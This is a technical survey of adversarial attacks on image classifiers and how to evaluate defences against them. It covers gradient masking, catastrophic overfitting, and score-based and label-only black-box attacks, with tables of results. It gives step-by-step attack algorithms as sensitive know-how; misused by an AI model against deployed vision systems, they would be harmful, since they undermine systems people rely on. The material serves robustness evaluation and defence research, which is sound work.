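In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that had been accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and that their designers had presented as secure against white-box attack. Seven depended on bad gradients. Unlike one-step training, these seven produced bad gradients by design, for example by including a step with no derivative or changing the image at random before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partially, mostly by repairing the gradient. For instance, they ran the step with no derivative normally but used a smooth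 approximation when computing derivatives, or they averaged gradients over the random changes.

They also listed five behaviours that suggest that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- **One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks.** An iterative attack with full access should always be at least as strong. If it loses, it has probably stuck at a local peak in the loss.
- **Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.** The reasoning needs more room and follows below.
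- **Attacks with no size limit fail on some images.** An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into a picture of something else, so every classifier should fail on every image.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.** They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points in the threat set.
- **A larger radius does not raise the success rate.** A larger ball contains the smaller one, so the attacker has strictly more to choose from.

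It is suspicious when a black-box attack beats a white-box gradient attack, because a white-box attacker could have run the same black-box attack. The most likely reason is a problem with the target's gradients, such as masking, which weakens only the attacks that use those gradients. Random search, a score-based attack, computes no gradients, and a transfer attack uses the gradients of a different network, so masking weakens neither.

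A gradient attack with too few steps or a poor loss can also do worse than a black-box or gradient-free attack on a network whose gradients are not masked, and such cases appeared in later comparisons.

In the example with one number, a gradient attack that always starts at $d=0$ fails at radius 1 and at every larger radius, which produces the two signs that concern perturbation size. Random sampling succeeds because the network is wrong on about 26% of the range, and transfer and the two-point slope succeed too. The only sign missing is a one-step attack beating an iterative one, since both fail. With enough random restarts of the iterative attack, all the signs disappear, although the network is the same. The signs therefore depend on the attack as well as the network.

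### The verdict on PGD training

PGD training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported, and noted that Mądry and colleagues had already tested for all five signs. They also warned that others had found adversarial training hard to scale to ImageNet, and that training on L-infinity changes gives only limited protection under other norms.

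When a defence had results on both MNIST and a harder dataset, they tested only the harder one, so their verdict does not cover the PGD-trained MNIST network. A label-only attack had shown that the L2 robustness PGD measured on that network was illusory, which is a clear case of a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one. They also said that the five behaviours "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients".

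A later use of the list shows how much the checks can miss. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, ran all five on a CIFAR-10 defence that adds a second network to correct the first one's labels. Accuracy was 76.81% after one step of PGD and 44.83% after 40 steps. It was 70.13% on images transferred from an adversarially trained network. Raising the PGD radius from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 lowered accuracy to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%, and an unlimited radius lowered it to 0%. For each image that PGD had failed to break, a search of 100,000 random points found no adversarial example.

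The defence passed all five checks, yet Zhou and colleagues reported that AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.43%, 5.4 points lower than PGD did. Two of the checks are easy to pass. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, random points will miss most adversarial examples whether or not the gradients are good. Transfer from a single surrogate is a weak black-box attack, so its failure is little evidence that a query-based attack would fail too.

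### Fast training and its sudden collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They started the one-step attack from a random point in the threat set instead of from the original image. With a few standard methods for speeding up training, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. The table shows some of their longer runs, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts at a radius of 8/255.

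| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8 levels from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10 levels from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16 levels from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
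| Seven PGD steps, with the same speed tricks | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues called the failure in the first and fourth rows catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, measured a CIFAR-10 network in this state. It correctly classified 92.89% of clean images and none under 20 steps of PGD. Its accuracy under FGSM was 96.94%, so the one-step attack was making the images easier to classify.

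Wong and colleagues suspected a lack of variety. A 16-level step from anywhere in the window always ends at its edge, so every pixel value moves by exactly eight levels, just as it does without a random start. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this idea by comparing ten-step PGD training with a version modified to remove the variety. The two networks kept 50.48% and 50.64% accuracy, so variety does not seem to matter. The paper instead proposes that a random start helps by making the total change shorter on average. A one-step attack assumes that the slope at its starting point holds all the way to its end point. This assumption, which fails in the example with ripples, is more likely to hold over a shorter distance.

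A shorter step only delays the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that training with a random start still collapses at larger radii. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the training data to about the 70th. More lasting remedies change the shape of the loss. GradAlign, for example, penalizes the network when its gradient at an image differs from its gradient at a random point nearby.

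The problem is still open, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) lists it as a central obstacle to fast adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the one-step change as a trigger that the network has learned to recognize, like the secret pattern in a backdoored model. These two explanations may well be compatible.

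### The collapse, batch by batch

The most detailed record is in Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, which retrained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights every 100 training updates. Between the last save before the collapse and the first one after it, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The agreement between the one-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

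Clean accuracy probably rises because the training attack has stopped working, so the network is in effect training on clean images. A weak multi-step attack also misses the collapse. Three PGD steps of two levels each, which cover only six of the eight levels the attacker may use, left the collapsed network with 86% accuracy. Comparing a black-box attack with three-step PGD at this point could have shown a large advantage for the black-box attack, but seven more gradient steps would have removed most of that advantage.

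Pan also interpolated linearly between a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, and the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value. This agrees with the 2017 account of the degenerate minimum and adds that the training loss is about the same at both ends and everywhere in between, so nothing pushes the weights back once they begin to drift.

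Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. It needs a training method that keeps the averaged weights robust, and it fails with plain FGSM training. A stronger one-step method had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. Adding the reset prevented every collapse and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Do black-box attacks win on one-step networks?

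In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Li and Yu (2022) compared one-step and multi-step training under gradient and gradient-free attacks. Their one-step method penalizes nonlinearity in the loss near each image. On CIFAR-10 it kept 49.6% accuracy under PGD and 51.8% under the Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores. A network trained with random-start FGSM kept 45.1% under PGD but 0% under the Square Attack.

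The numbers behind this apparently enormous black-box win cannot all describe one network. Li and Yu also report 41.5% for the random-start network under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, so it should have reduced accuracy to zero. Elsewhere they list the same method with a robust accuracy of 0.00%. They may have run the Square Attack on a copy that had collapsed, in which case PGD would have broken it too. The PGD-trained network has a similar problem, with 43.4% under AutoAttack but 37.9% under the Square Attack alone, so neither row is good evidence of a win.

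The numbers from Sriramanan and colleagues are more consistent with one another. They compared Wong and colleagues' training method with PGD training on two datasets. Their own gradient attack, GAMA, increases the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to that of the correct class. For the first 25 of its 100 steps, it also rewards any change in the network's output, which smooths out small bumps in the loss.

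| Dataset | Training | PGD, 500 steps | GAMA | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One step, random start | 46.03% | 43.85% | 52.46% | 43.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 46.96% | 44.94% | 52.64% | 44.57% |
| MNIST | One step, random start | 91.37% | 87.27% | 79.66% | 79.02% |
| MNIST | PGD | 93.98% | 92.80% | 91.99% | 91.81% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on both networks is about six points higher under the black-box attack than under PGD, so one-step training that has not collapsed seems to leave the gradients usable. If it has collapsed, PGD with enough steps brings accuracy to zero, and no black-box attack can do better.

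On MNIST, by contrast, the Square Attack fooled the one-step network on about 1,170 more of the 10,000 test images than PGD with 500 steps did. GAMA closed only about a third of that gap. All four AutoAttack methods together left accuracy at 79.02%, so the three gradient attacks among them added almost nothing to what the Square Attack had found. One-step training had masked the gradients well enough to defeat several gradient attacks. The Square Attack also beat PGD by two points and GAMA by 0.8 on the PGD-trained network, where one-step training cannot be the reason.

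## 2018: estimating gradients from scores, and the first test of PGD-trained networks

If a black-box attack that beats a gradient attack is a sign of masked gradients, the obvious way to check a PGD-trained network for them is to run a strong black-box attack on it. The transfer attacks of 2017 were too weak for this. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reported a better test on CIFAR-10. Its attack, SPSA, queries the target for its scores and estimates the gradient from how the scores change.

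### SPSA step by step

SPSA stands for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, an optimization method that James Spall published in 1992. The attacker wants to lower the margin $f$, the score of the correct class minus the best wrong score, until it falls below zero and the network errs. Let $D$ be the number of pixel values in the image. From a random point in the threat set, the attacker repeats these steps:

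1. Draw $n$ random directions $v_1,\dots,v_n$. Each is a list of $D$ entries, and each entry is +1 or -1 with equal probability.
2. For each direction, query the network at $x+\delta v_i$ and at $x-\delta v_i$. Every pixel value moves at once, by the same small amount $\delta$.
3. Turn the two margins into an estimate of the whole gradient:
$$g_i = \frac{f(x+\delta v_i)-f(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i .$$
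4. Average the $n$ estimates.
5. Step against the average, and project the image back into the threat set.

The third step assigns the same measured slope to every pixel value, changing only the sign. An image with three pixel values shows why this works. Suppose the margin is linear and its true gradient is (3, -1, 0.5).

| Direction | Measured slope | Estimate of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, -1, +1) | 4.5 | (4.5, -4.5, 4.5) |
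| (+1, +1, -1) | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5, -1.5) |
| (+1, +1, +1) | 2.5 | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
| (+1, -1, -1) | 3.5 | (3.5, -3.5, -3.5) |
| **Average** | | **(3, -1, 0.5)** |

The average is exact even though each row is a poor estimate, because a pixel value's own slope always enters its estimate with the correct sign, while the slopes of the other pixel values enter with random signs and cancel out. The first two rows average to (3, -1.5, 1.5), which already has all three signs right.

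Three pixel values give only four distinct directions, because $v$ and $-v$ produce the same estimate. A CIFAR-10 image has $2^{3071}$, so the attacker can only sample them. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step for up to 100 steps, or as many as 1.6 million queries per image. They set $\delta$ to 0.01, about two and a half pixel levels, and stopped early once the margin fell below -5. They chose these settings to find adversarial examples reliably, without trying to save queries.

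### Natural evolution strategies

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) adapted a close relative, natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws each direction from a Gaussian distribution, so some pixel values move further than others, and also queries the opposite of each direction. The estimated gradient then replaces the true one in the usual PGD update, including the sign and projection steps. The reasoning behind NES also differs, because it looks for an image whose loss is high on average when Gaussian noise is added to it.

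NES made an undefended ImageNet network predict a randomly chosen wrong class for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. An earlier attack, ZOO, estimated the gradient one pixel value at a time, and the network's input has 268,203 values.

The choice between signs and Gaussian noise hardly matters. Uesato and colleagues ran all three attacks against an undefended network on 100 ImageNet images. With 256 slope measurements per step, SPSA reduced accuracy to 29%, NES to 30% and ZOO to 72%. With 2,048, SPSA and NES each reduced it to 2% and ZOO to 43%.

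### What a finite step sees, and what it misses

An exact gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, while SPSA estimates the slope from two points $2\delta$ apart. Suppose the loss has a steady trend plus ripples of height $a$ and wavelength $\lambda$. The ripples can add as much as $2\pi a/\lambda$ to the exact slope, which grows without limit as they get narrower, but at most $a/\delta$ to the two-point slope. In the one-number example from the section on one-step training, the ripples can change the exact slope by as much as 4, which is larger than the trend of -1. They change a slope measured half a unit to either side by at most 0.4.

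Averaging over many directions smooths the loss further. On average, the NES estimate equals the gradient of the loss blurred with Gaussian noise. *A Dimension-Insensitive Algorithm for Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2021) uses sign vectors and a similar blur, which averages the loss over all $2^D$ possible sign steps.

A finite step can also capture jumps in the loss that an exact gradient misses. The k-Winners-Take-All defence has a loss made of small plateaus with jumps between them, and an exact gradient gives only the slope within one plateau. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) therefore suggests estimating gradients from differences over a larger region.

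This works only if the step is longer than the plateaus. If the scores are the same at $x+\delta v$ and $x-\delta v$, the estimate is zero. Uesato and colleagues point out that replacing a network's final probabilities with a hard choice of class makes its output non-differentiable without removing any adversarial examples. The scores then change only at the boundary between two classes. More than $\delta$ away from the boundary, the SPSA estimate and the exact gradient are both zero, so agreement between them would not be useful evidence.

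The attacker can enlarge $\delta$, but over longer distances the loss may curve enough to make the estimate inaccurate. A step that moves every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 already has an L2 length of 0.55. When $\delta$ is very small, dividing by $2\delta$ amplifies rounding errors and noise in the scores.

Random noise inside a network can defeat attacks that estimate gradients from scores. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 defence that adds such noise, so that two queries on the same image return different scores. It kept 78.7% accuracy under SPSA and 79.7% under NES, the highest of the eight networks they tested. An iterative gradient attack that accounted for the randomness reduced its accuracy to 23.5%. When score-based attacks do this much worse than a gradient attack, their failure is very weak evidence that the network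 is robust.

### What dimension costs

How good is the estimate from $n$ directions? Assume that the loss is linear over the distances the attacker probes, with gradient $g$. The measured slope along $v_i$ is then exactly $v_i\cdot g$, and the averaged estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i\cdot g)\,v_i .$$

Its expected value is $g$. Entry $j$ of the estimate is $g_j$ plus noise from all the other entries, and the variance of that noise is $(\lVert g\rVert^2-g_j^2)/n$. Summed over the $D$ entries, the noise has an expected squared length of $(D-1)\lVert g\rVert^2/n$. The estimate therefore has a squared length of about $\lVert g\rVert^2\,(1+(D-1)/n)$, while its component along the true gradient has a length of about $\lVert g\rVert$. Dividing one length by the other gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same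 way:

$$\cos(\hat g, g)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(D-1)/n}} .$$

For NES, the derivation is the same with $D+1$ in place of $D-1$.

| Directions per step | Queries per step | Cosine, CIFAR-10 ($D$ = 3,072) | Cosine, ImageNet ($D$ = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The estimated gradient needs about $D/3$ directions to reach a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true gradient. At two queries per direction, each step of the attack takes 2,048 queries on CIFAR-10 and about 100,000 on ImageNet with 224 by 224 pixel images. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient using roughly as much computation as a few queries.

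Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, proved that when the queries are few compared with the dimension, NES does about as well as least squares, the best estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. (With $n$ random directions, least squares reaches a cosine of about $\sqrt{n/D}$ with the true gradient, which is 0.29 for 256 directions on CIFAR-10, against 0.28 for SPSA.) An attacker with prior knowledge can do better. Gradients at successive steps had a cosine of about 0.9 on an undefended ImageNet network, and neighbouring pixels tended to have similar gradients. Using both facts cut the number of queries by a factor of two to four.

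Rough gradient estimates can fool undefended networks. In the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues took a single gradient step of 0.05 with the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest, and still fooled the network on more than 60% of the images. In an attack with many steps, the errors also partly cancel because the attacker draws new directions at each step.

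Attacks on PGD-trained networks need more accurate gradient estimates. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reports SPSA attacks on one such network on CIFAR-10 at four batch sizes. The table lists the results beside the cosine from the formula, using the batch size as the number of directions.

| Directions per step | Cosine from the formula | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
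| 256 | 0.28 | 60.67% |
| 512 | 0.38 | 58.10% |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 55.82% |
| 2,048 | 0.63 | 54.37% |
| Exact gradient (PGD, 20 steps) | 1 | 50.03% |

Each doubling of the queries broke more images, but the gain per doubling shrank from 2.6 points to 1.5. The largest SPSA run was still more than four points behind an attack that used 20 gradients. A test that stopped at 256 directions would have overestimated the network's robustness by more than ten points.

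### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues gave a name to what an attack misses. Let $L(\theta)$ be the true adversarial risk, the average over test images of the worst loss anywhere in the threat set. Let $\hat L(\theta,a)$ be the average loss on the images that attack $a$ actually produces. The network's obscurity to attack $a$ is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,a) = L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,a).$$

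If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, obscurity to attack $a$ is the share of test images that have an adversarial example $a$ fails to find. Among the ten images in the first section, attack A fooled the network on four and the two attacks together fooled it on six, so the network's obscurity to attack A is at least 20%.

Nobody can compute $L$, and therefore obscurity, for a large network. But $L$ is at least $\hat L(\theta,b)$ for any second attack $b$, so the obscurity to $a$ is at least $\hat L(\theta,b)-\hat L(\theta,a)$.

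The definition covers more than masked gradients, because $a$ can be any attack. For example, the randomized network in Dong and colleagues' benchmark is very obscure to SPSA but much less obscure to an adapted gradient attack. Uesato and colleagues call a network transparent if some efficient attack leaves little obscurity, and they argue that defenders should want transparency. Adversarial training depends on it, because the trainer has to find adversarial examples quickly and gradient-free methods are orders of magnitude too slow.

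### Five defences, one of them adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues then tested five defences. They expected beforehand that the original evaluation of adversarial training would have found adversarial examples if there were any, but that the evaluations of the other four defences would not have. They used 1,000 random test images, with an L-infinity radius of eight pixel levels on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

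| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the new attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | at most about 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% | gradients averaged over the randomness |
| Denoising network before the classifier | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD through both networks |
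| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% | SPSA together with PGD |

The largest black-box win is against PixelDefend. Before classifying an image, this defense changes each pixel by up to 16 levels to make the image more probable according to a PixelCNN, a model trained on ordinary pictures. It does this in many small steps, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through them. SPSA avoids this problem because it uses only the final scores. Each query took so much computation that Uesato and colleagues could attack only 100 images, but the 65-point fall in accuracy is far too large to be sampling error.

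Attacks that used gradients could also break these defences. In the same year, Athalye and colleagues replaced the purification step's useless gradient with an approximation and reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% at nearly the same radius. They also found that putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network added nothing to its robustness. The denoising defence had won the 2017 competition in which an ensemble-trained network led the opening round. It lost almost no accuracy to adversarial images made against the undefended classifier, but ordinary PGD broke it when run through both the denoiser and the classifier.

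### SPSA against PGD, image by image

PGD training was the only defence that Uesato and colleagues had not expected to hide weaknesses from gradient attacks. They tested it anyway, because it could have taught the network to mask its gradients more subtly than one-step training does.

The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only two images in 1,000, while PGD succeeded where SPSA failed on about 40. Adding SPSA to PGD therefore lowered the measured accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with at least 65 points for PixelDefend.

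Success rates don't distinguish an attack that nearly fools the network from one that gets nowhere, so Uesato and colleagues also plotted, in an appendix, each image's final margin after SPSA against its final margin after PGD. The two margins were close on almost all images, and SPSA's was clearly lower on only a few. SPSA therefore generally came not much closer than PGD to fooling the network, even on images that neither attack broke.

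This is good evidence against masking by small ripples in the loss, like those left by one-step training. With 8,192 directions, the formula gives SPSA's estimate a cosine of 0.85, so SPSA estimated the slope over a few pixel levels fairly well, and following that slope gave the same result as following the exact gradient. Such ripples would have made the two attacks' results differ.

The test is much less informative about isolated peaks. SPSA is still a hill-climber that starts at a random point, follows a slightly blurred slope and stops where the slope flattens. If an adversarial example lies in a small region that no slope leads to, both attacks will miss it and their margins will still agree. The count of two images is also small, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate of up to about 0.7%.

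Uesato and colleagues called their result "far from conclusive", but they thought that it and Mądry and colleagues' random restarts supported the view that PGD is a near-optimal attack on differentiable classifiers. They also cited the exact solver's results on very small networks. Those results are mixed evidence, since the solver had often found much smaller adversarial changes than the gradient attack had. They ran the adversarial training test only on CIFAR-10, so it didn't show what would happen on MNIST, where random search later beat PGD.

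### Stronger and weaker score-based attacks

A year later, *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) used scores more effectively and nearly matched gradient attacks. Instead of estimating the gradient at a point, it learns the centre of a Gaussian distribution from which most samples, after projection into the threat set, fool the network. In each round it draws 300 samples, scores them, and moves the centre towards those with the lowest margins. Because it projects the samples before querying the network, every score belongs to an image the attacker could use.

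NATTACK, a black-box attack, fooled Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on 47.9% of 1,000 correctly classified images. NES succeeded on 40.3%, ZOO on 16.9%, and the white-box gradient attack on 46.9%. NATTACK therefore succeeded on about ten more images than the gradient attack, using up to 600 rounds (180,000 queries) and extra tuning for the images on which it first failed.

A more careful gradient attack would probably have erased that lead. The network classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly, so the two success rates correspond to accuracies of about 45.5% under NATTACK and 46.4% under the gradient attack. PGD with ten restarts had already reduced accuracy to 45.21% on the public challenge for this network, though over the full test set. Dong and colleagues later tested a PGD-trained network and measured 48.6% accuracy under NATTACK, limited to 20,000 queries, and 48.3% under a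 single run of an iterative gradient attack. With the same query limit, accuracy was 61.1% under SPSA and 65.5% under NES, so relying on either would have overestimated the network's robustness by about 13 points or more.

ImageNet images have so many dimensions that SPSA is nearly useless as a check for masked gradients. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) ran it on three adversarially trained networks with 4,096 samples per step and 100 steps, aiming for a random wrong class within a radius of 16/255. It succeeded on about 2% of images for each network, while 100 steps of PGD succeeded on 27% for the one with built-in feature denoising. The formula gives SPSA a cosine of 0.16 here, and an attack this weak could hardly have exposed masked gradients, though Zoran and colleagues took its weakness as further evidence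 that their own network's gradients were not masked.

### The 2022 comparison

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran SPSA, PGD and AutoAttack on a broad collection of CIFAR-10 networks, including eleven from published defences. The SPSA attack was light, with 256 samples per step and 15 steps. The accuracies are all whole or half percentages, so the test sets probably held only 100 or 200 images, and gaps of two or three points are too small to be meaningful. The table gives some of the results at a radius of 8/255.

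| Network | One gradient step (FGSM) | PGD, 25 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training at 8/255 | 35% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |
| FGSM training at 8/255, collapsed | 73% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 77% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Step-LL training at 16/255 | 57% | 3% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary training with clipped weight updates | 54% | 11.5% | 41% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76% | 73.5% | 73% | 39% |
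| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67% | 39% |

Gomes singled out the last six networks as masking their gradients. On the first three, which came from one-step training, SPSA beat the one-step attack by at least 49 points, but PGD did at least as well as SPSA. On the network with clipped updates, SPSA did about 30 points worse than PGD, and AutoAttack then succeeded on every image that had withstood both. Comparing SPSA with PGD would have flagged none of these four networks.

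SPSA and PGD tied on Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, two published defences that train on perturbed images. Uesato and colleagues had found the same tie on the PGD-trained network and taken it as reassuring. But on these two defences, AutoAttack broke about 30 more images in every 100. The tie was a warning sign, because this SPSA used so few queries that it should have lost to PGD. On the nine other published defences, it left between 2.5 and 12.5 points more accuracy than PGD.

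Gomes also found warning signs that take less computation than a black-box attack. One is a low cosine between the perturbations made by FGSM and ten-step PGD. The cosine was between 0.65 and 0.77 on the nine unremarkable defences, 0.45 on Adversarial Interpolation, 0.48 on Feature Scatter, and 0.07 on the network trained with FGSM at 16/255.

Gradients were enough to break Feature Scatter. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* measured its accuracy at 70.85% under 20 steps of PGD and 58.46% when PGD used a margin loss instead. A different white-box attack, listed in the paper's tables as a feature attack, reduced the accuracy to 37.45%.

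## 2018 to 2019: attacks that see only the predicted label

SPSA and NES start near the original image and follow the slope of the scores, so they stop where the slope is flat. An attacker who sees only the predicted label cannot start that way, because a small change to a correctly classified image nearly always returns the same label. Label-only attacks therefore begin with an image, however distorted, that the network already misclassifies, and reduce its difference from the original while keeping it misclassified. On one PGD-trained MNIST network, this approach found errors that attacks using exact gradients, estimated gradients and transfer had all missed.

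### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues designed the first attack of this kind that worked on large image networks. It looks for the smallest L2 change that causes an error:

1. Draw images of pure noise until the network misclassifies one.
2. Take a random step from the current image, scaled to a set fraction of its distance from the original, and project the result so that this distance stays the same. The step is sideways, along a sphere centred on the original.
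3. Query the network. If it still errs, take a small step straight towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if the error survives. Otherwise stay put.
5. Adjust both step sizes and repeat until the step towards the original has shrunk almost to nothing.

The sideways steps also show how straight the boundary between right and wrong answers is. If it is nearly straight over the length of a step, about half of the steps should land on the wrong-answer side. When far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps.

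On undefended networks, this simple walk did about as well as gradient attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, the median change, converted to L2 distance, was about 0.13 for the Boundary Attack, 0.13 for DeepFool (a gradient attack that steps towards the nearest class boundary) and 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, the median was about 1.7 for the Boundary Attack and 1.3 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

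### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack wastes many of its queries, since a failed step teaches it nothing except to try again. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures as well. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. Binary search along the line between the current misclassified image and the original, which gives a point $x_t$ just on the wrong side of the boundary.
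2. Query $B$ points at a small distance $\delta$ from $x_t$, in random directions $u_1,\dots,u_B$ of length 1. Record $\phi=+1$ where the network errs and $\phi=-1$ where it is correct, and combine the answers:
$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)-\bar\phi\big)\,u_b .$$
3. Move along $\hat g$, or along its sign for an L-infinity attack. The first trial step is the distance to the original divided by $\sqrt t$, and the attack halves it until the network errs at the new point.

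At the decision boundary, the label after a small step in direction $u_b$ shows whether the margin rises (+1) or falls (−1) in that direction. Multiplying each direction by its sign and averaging the results estimates the gradient. Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one sign tends to occur more often than the other. Subtracting the average sign, $\bar\phi$, from each sign corrects for this.

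How much does the attacker lose by seeing labels instead of scores? The calculation for SPSA carries over. If the boundary is flat near $x_t$, each signed direction has an average component of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi D)}$ along the true gradient, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. The average of $B$ of them then makes an angle with the gradient whose cosine is

$$\cos(\hat g,g)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\pi D/2-1)/B}} .$$

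On CIFAR-10 that gives 0.14 for 100 labels and 0.41 for 1,000. An attacker with scores at the same points would still need about 64% as many queries for the same accuracy. The larger disadvantage of having only labels is that the attacker has to find the boundary and keep returning to it.

Chen and colleagues start with 100 directions per round and increase the number as the attack continues. After 1,000 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the median change was 0.023, or six pixel levels, for their L-infinity version and 0.127, or 32 levels, for the Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues had built for L2 distance.

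### RayS

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, did without gradient estimates altogether. PGD's L-infinity changes mostly end at corners of the threat set, where every pixel value has moved up or down by the full radius. So RayS considers only patterns $d$ made of +1s and -1s, one for each pixel value, and looks for the pattern along which an error comes soonest:

$$\min_{d\in\{-1,+1\}^D} g(d),\qquad g(d)=\min\{r>0 : f(x+r\,d)\neq y\},$$

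with $f$ here standing for the predicted label.

RayS starts with a sign pattern of all +1s and uses binary search to find the distance to the decision boundary in that direction. It then flips the signs in one block of the pattern and queries the network once, at the best distance so far along the new direction. If the network misclassifies that point, RayS keeps the new pattern and runs a binary search for the shorter distance. Otherwise, it discards the pattern. The first block is the whole image, and later blocks are halves, quarters and so on, down to single pixel values.

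RayS is fast because it tests each new pattern with a single query. Narrowing a range of 0.3 down to 0.001 takes about nine queries, and RayS does this only when the new pattern is an improvement. The single-query test assumes that a network that is correct at some distance along a ray is also correct at every shorter distance, which may not be true.

On CIFAR-10, going through every block size once takes 7,167 checks, plus the binary searches. With enough queries, RayS ends at a sign pattern that no single flip can improve, so it can get stuck, as PGD can. But RayS compares distances to actual misclassifications, while PGD compares loss values.

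### From a distance to a robust accuracy

PGD searches a ball of fixed radius around each image and either finds an error or doesn't. A label-only attack instead returns the distance from each image to the closest adversarial example it finds. Robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is then the fraction of images whose distance is more than $\varepsilon$, where images the network already misclassifies have distance zero.

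Suppose a tester runs a label-only attack on ten images, and also runs PGD at many radii to find the smallest at which it succeeds. These distances are invented and are in pixel levels.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Label-only attack | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 17 | 22 |

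PGD and the label-only attack find distances within a level or two of each other on most images, with medians of 8.5 and 9. PGD looks much stronger at the usual radius of eight levels, where it leaves 50% accuracy and the label-only attack leaves 70%, but that gap comes from images 4 and 5, where the label-only attack missed that radius by one level. At ten levels PGD leaves 40% and the label-only attack 30%, and at twelve they tie.

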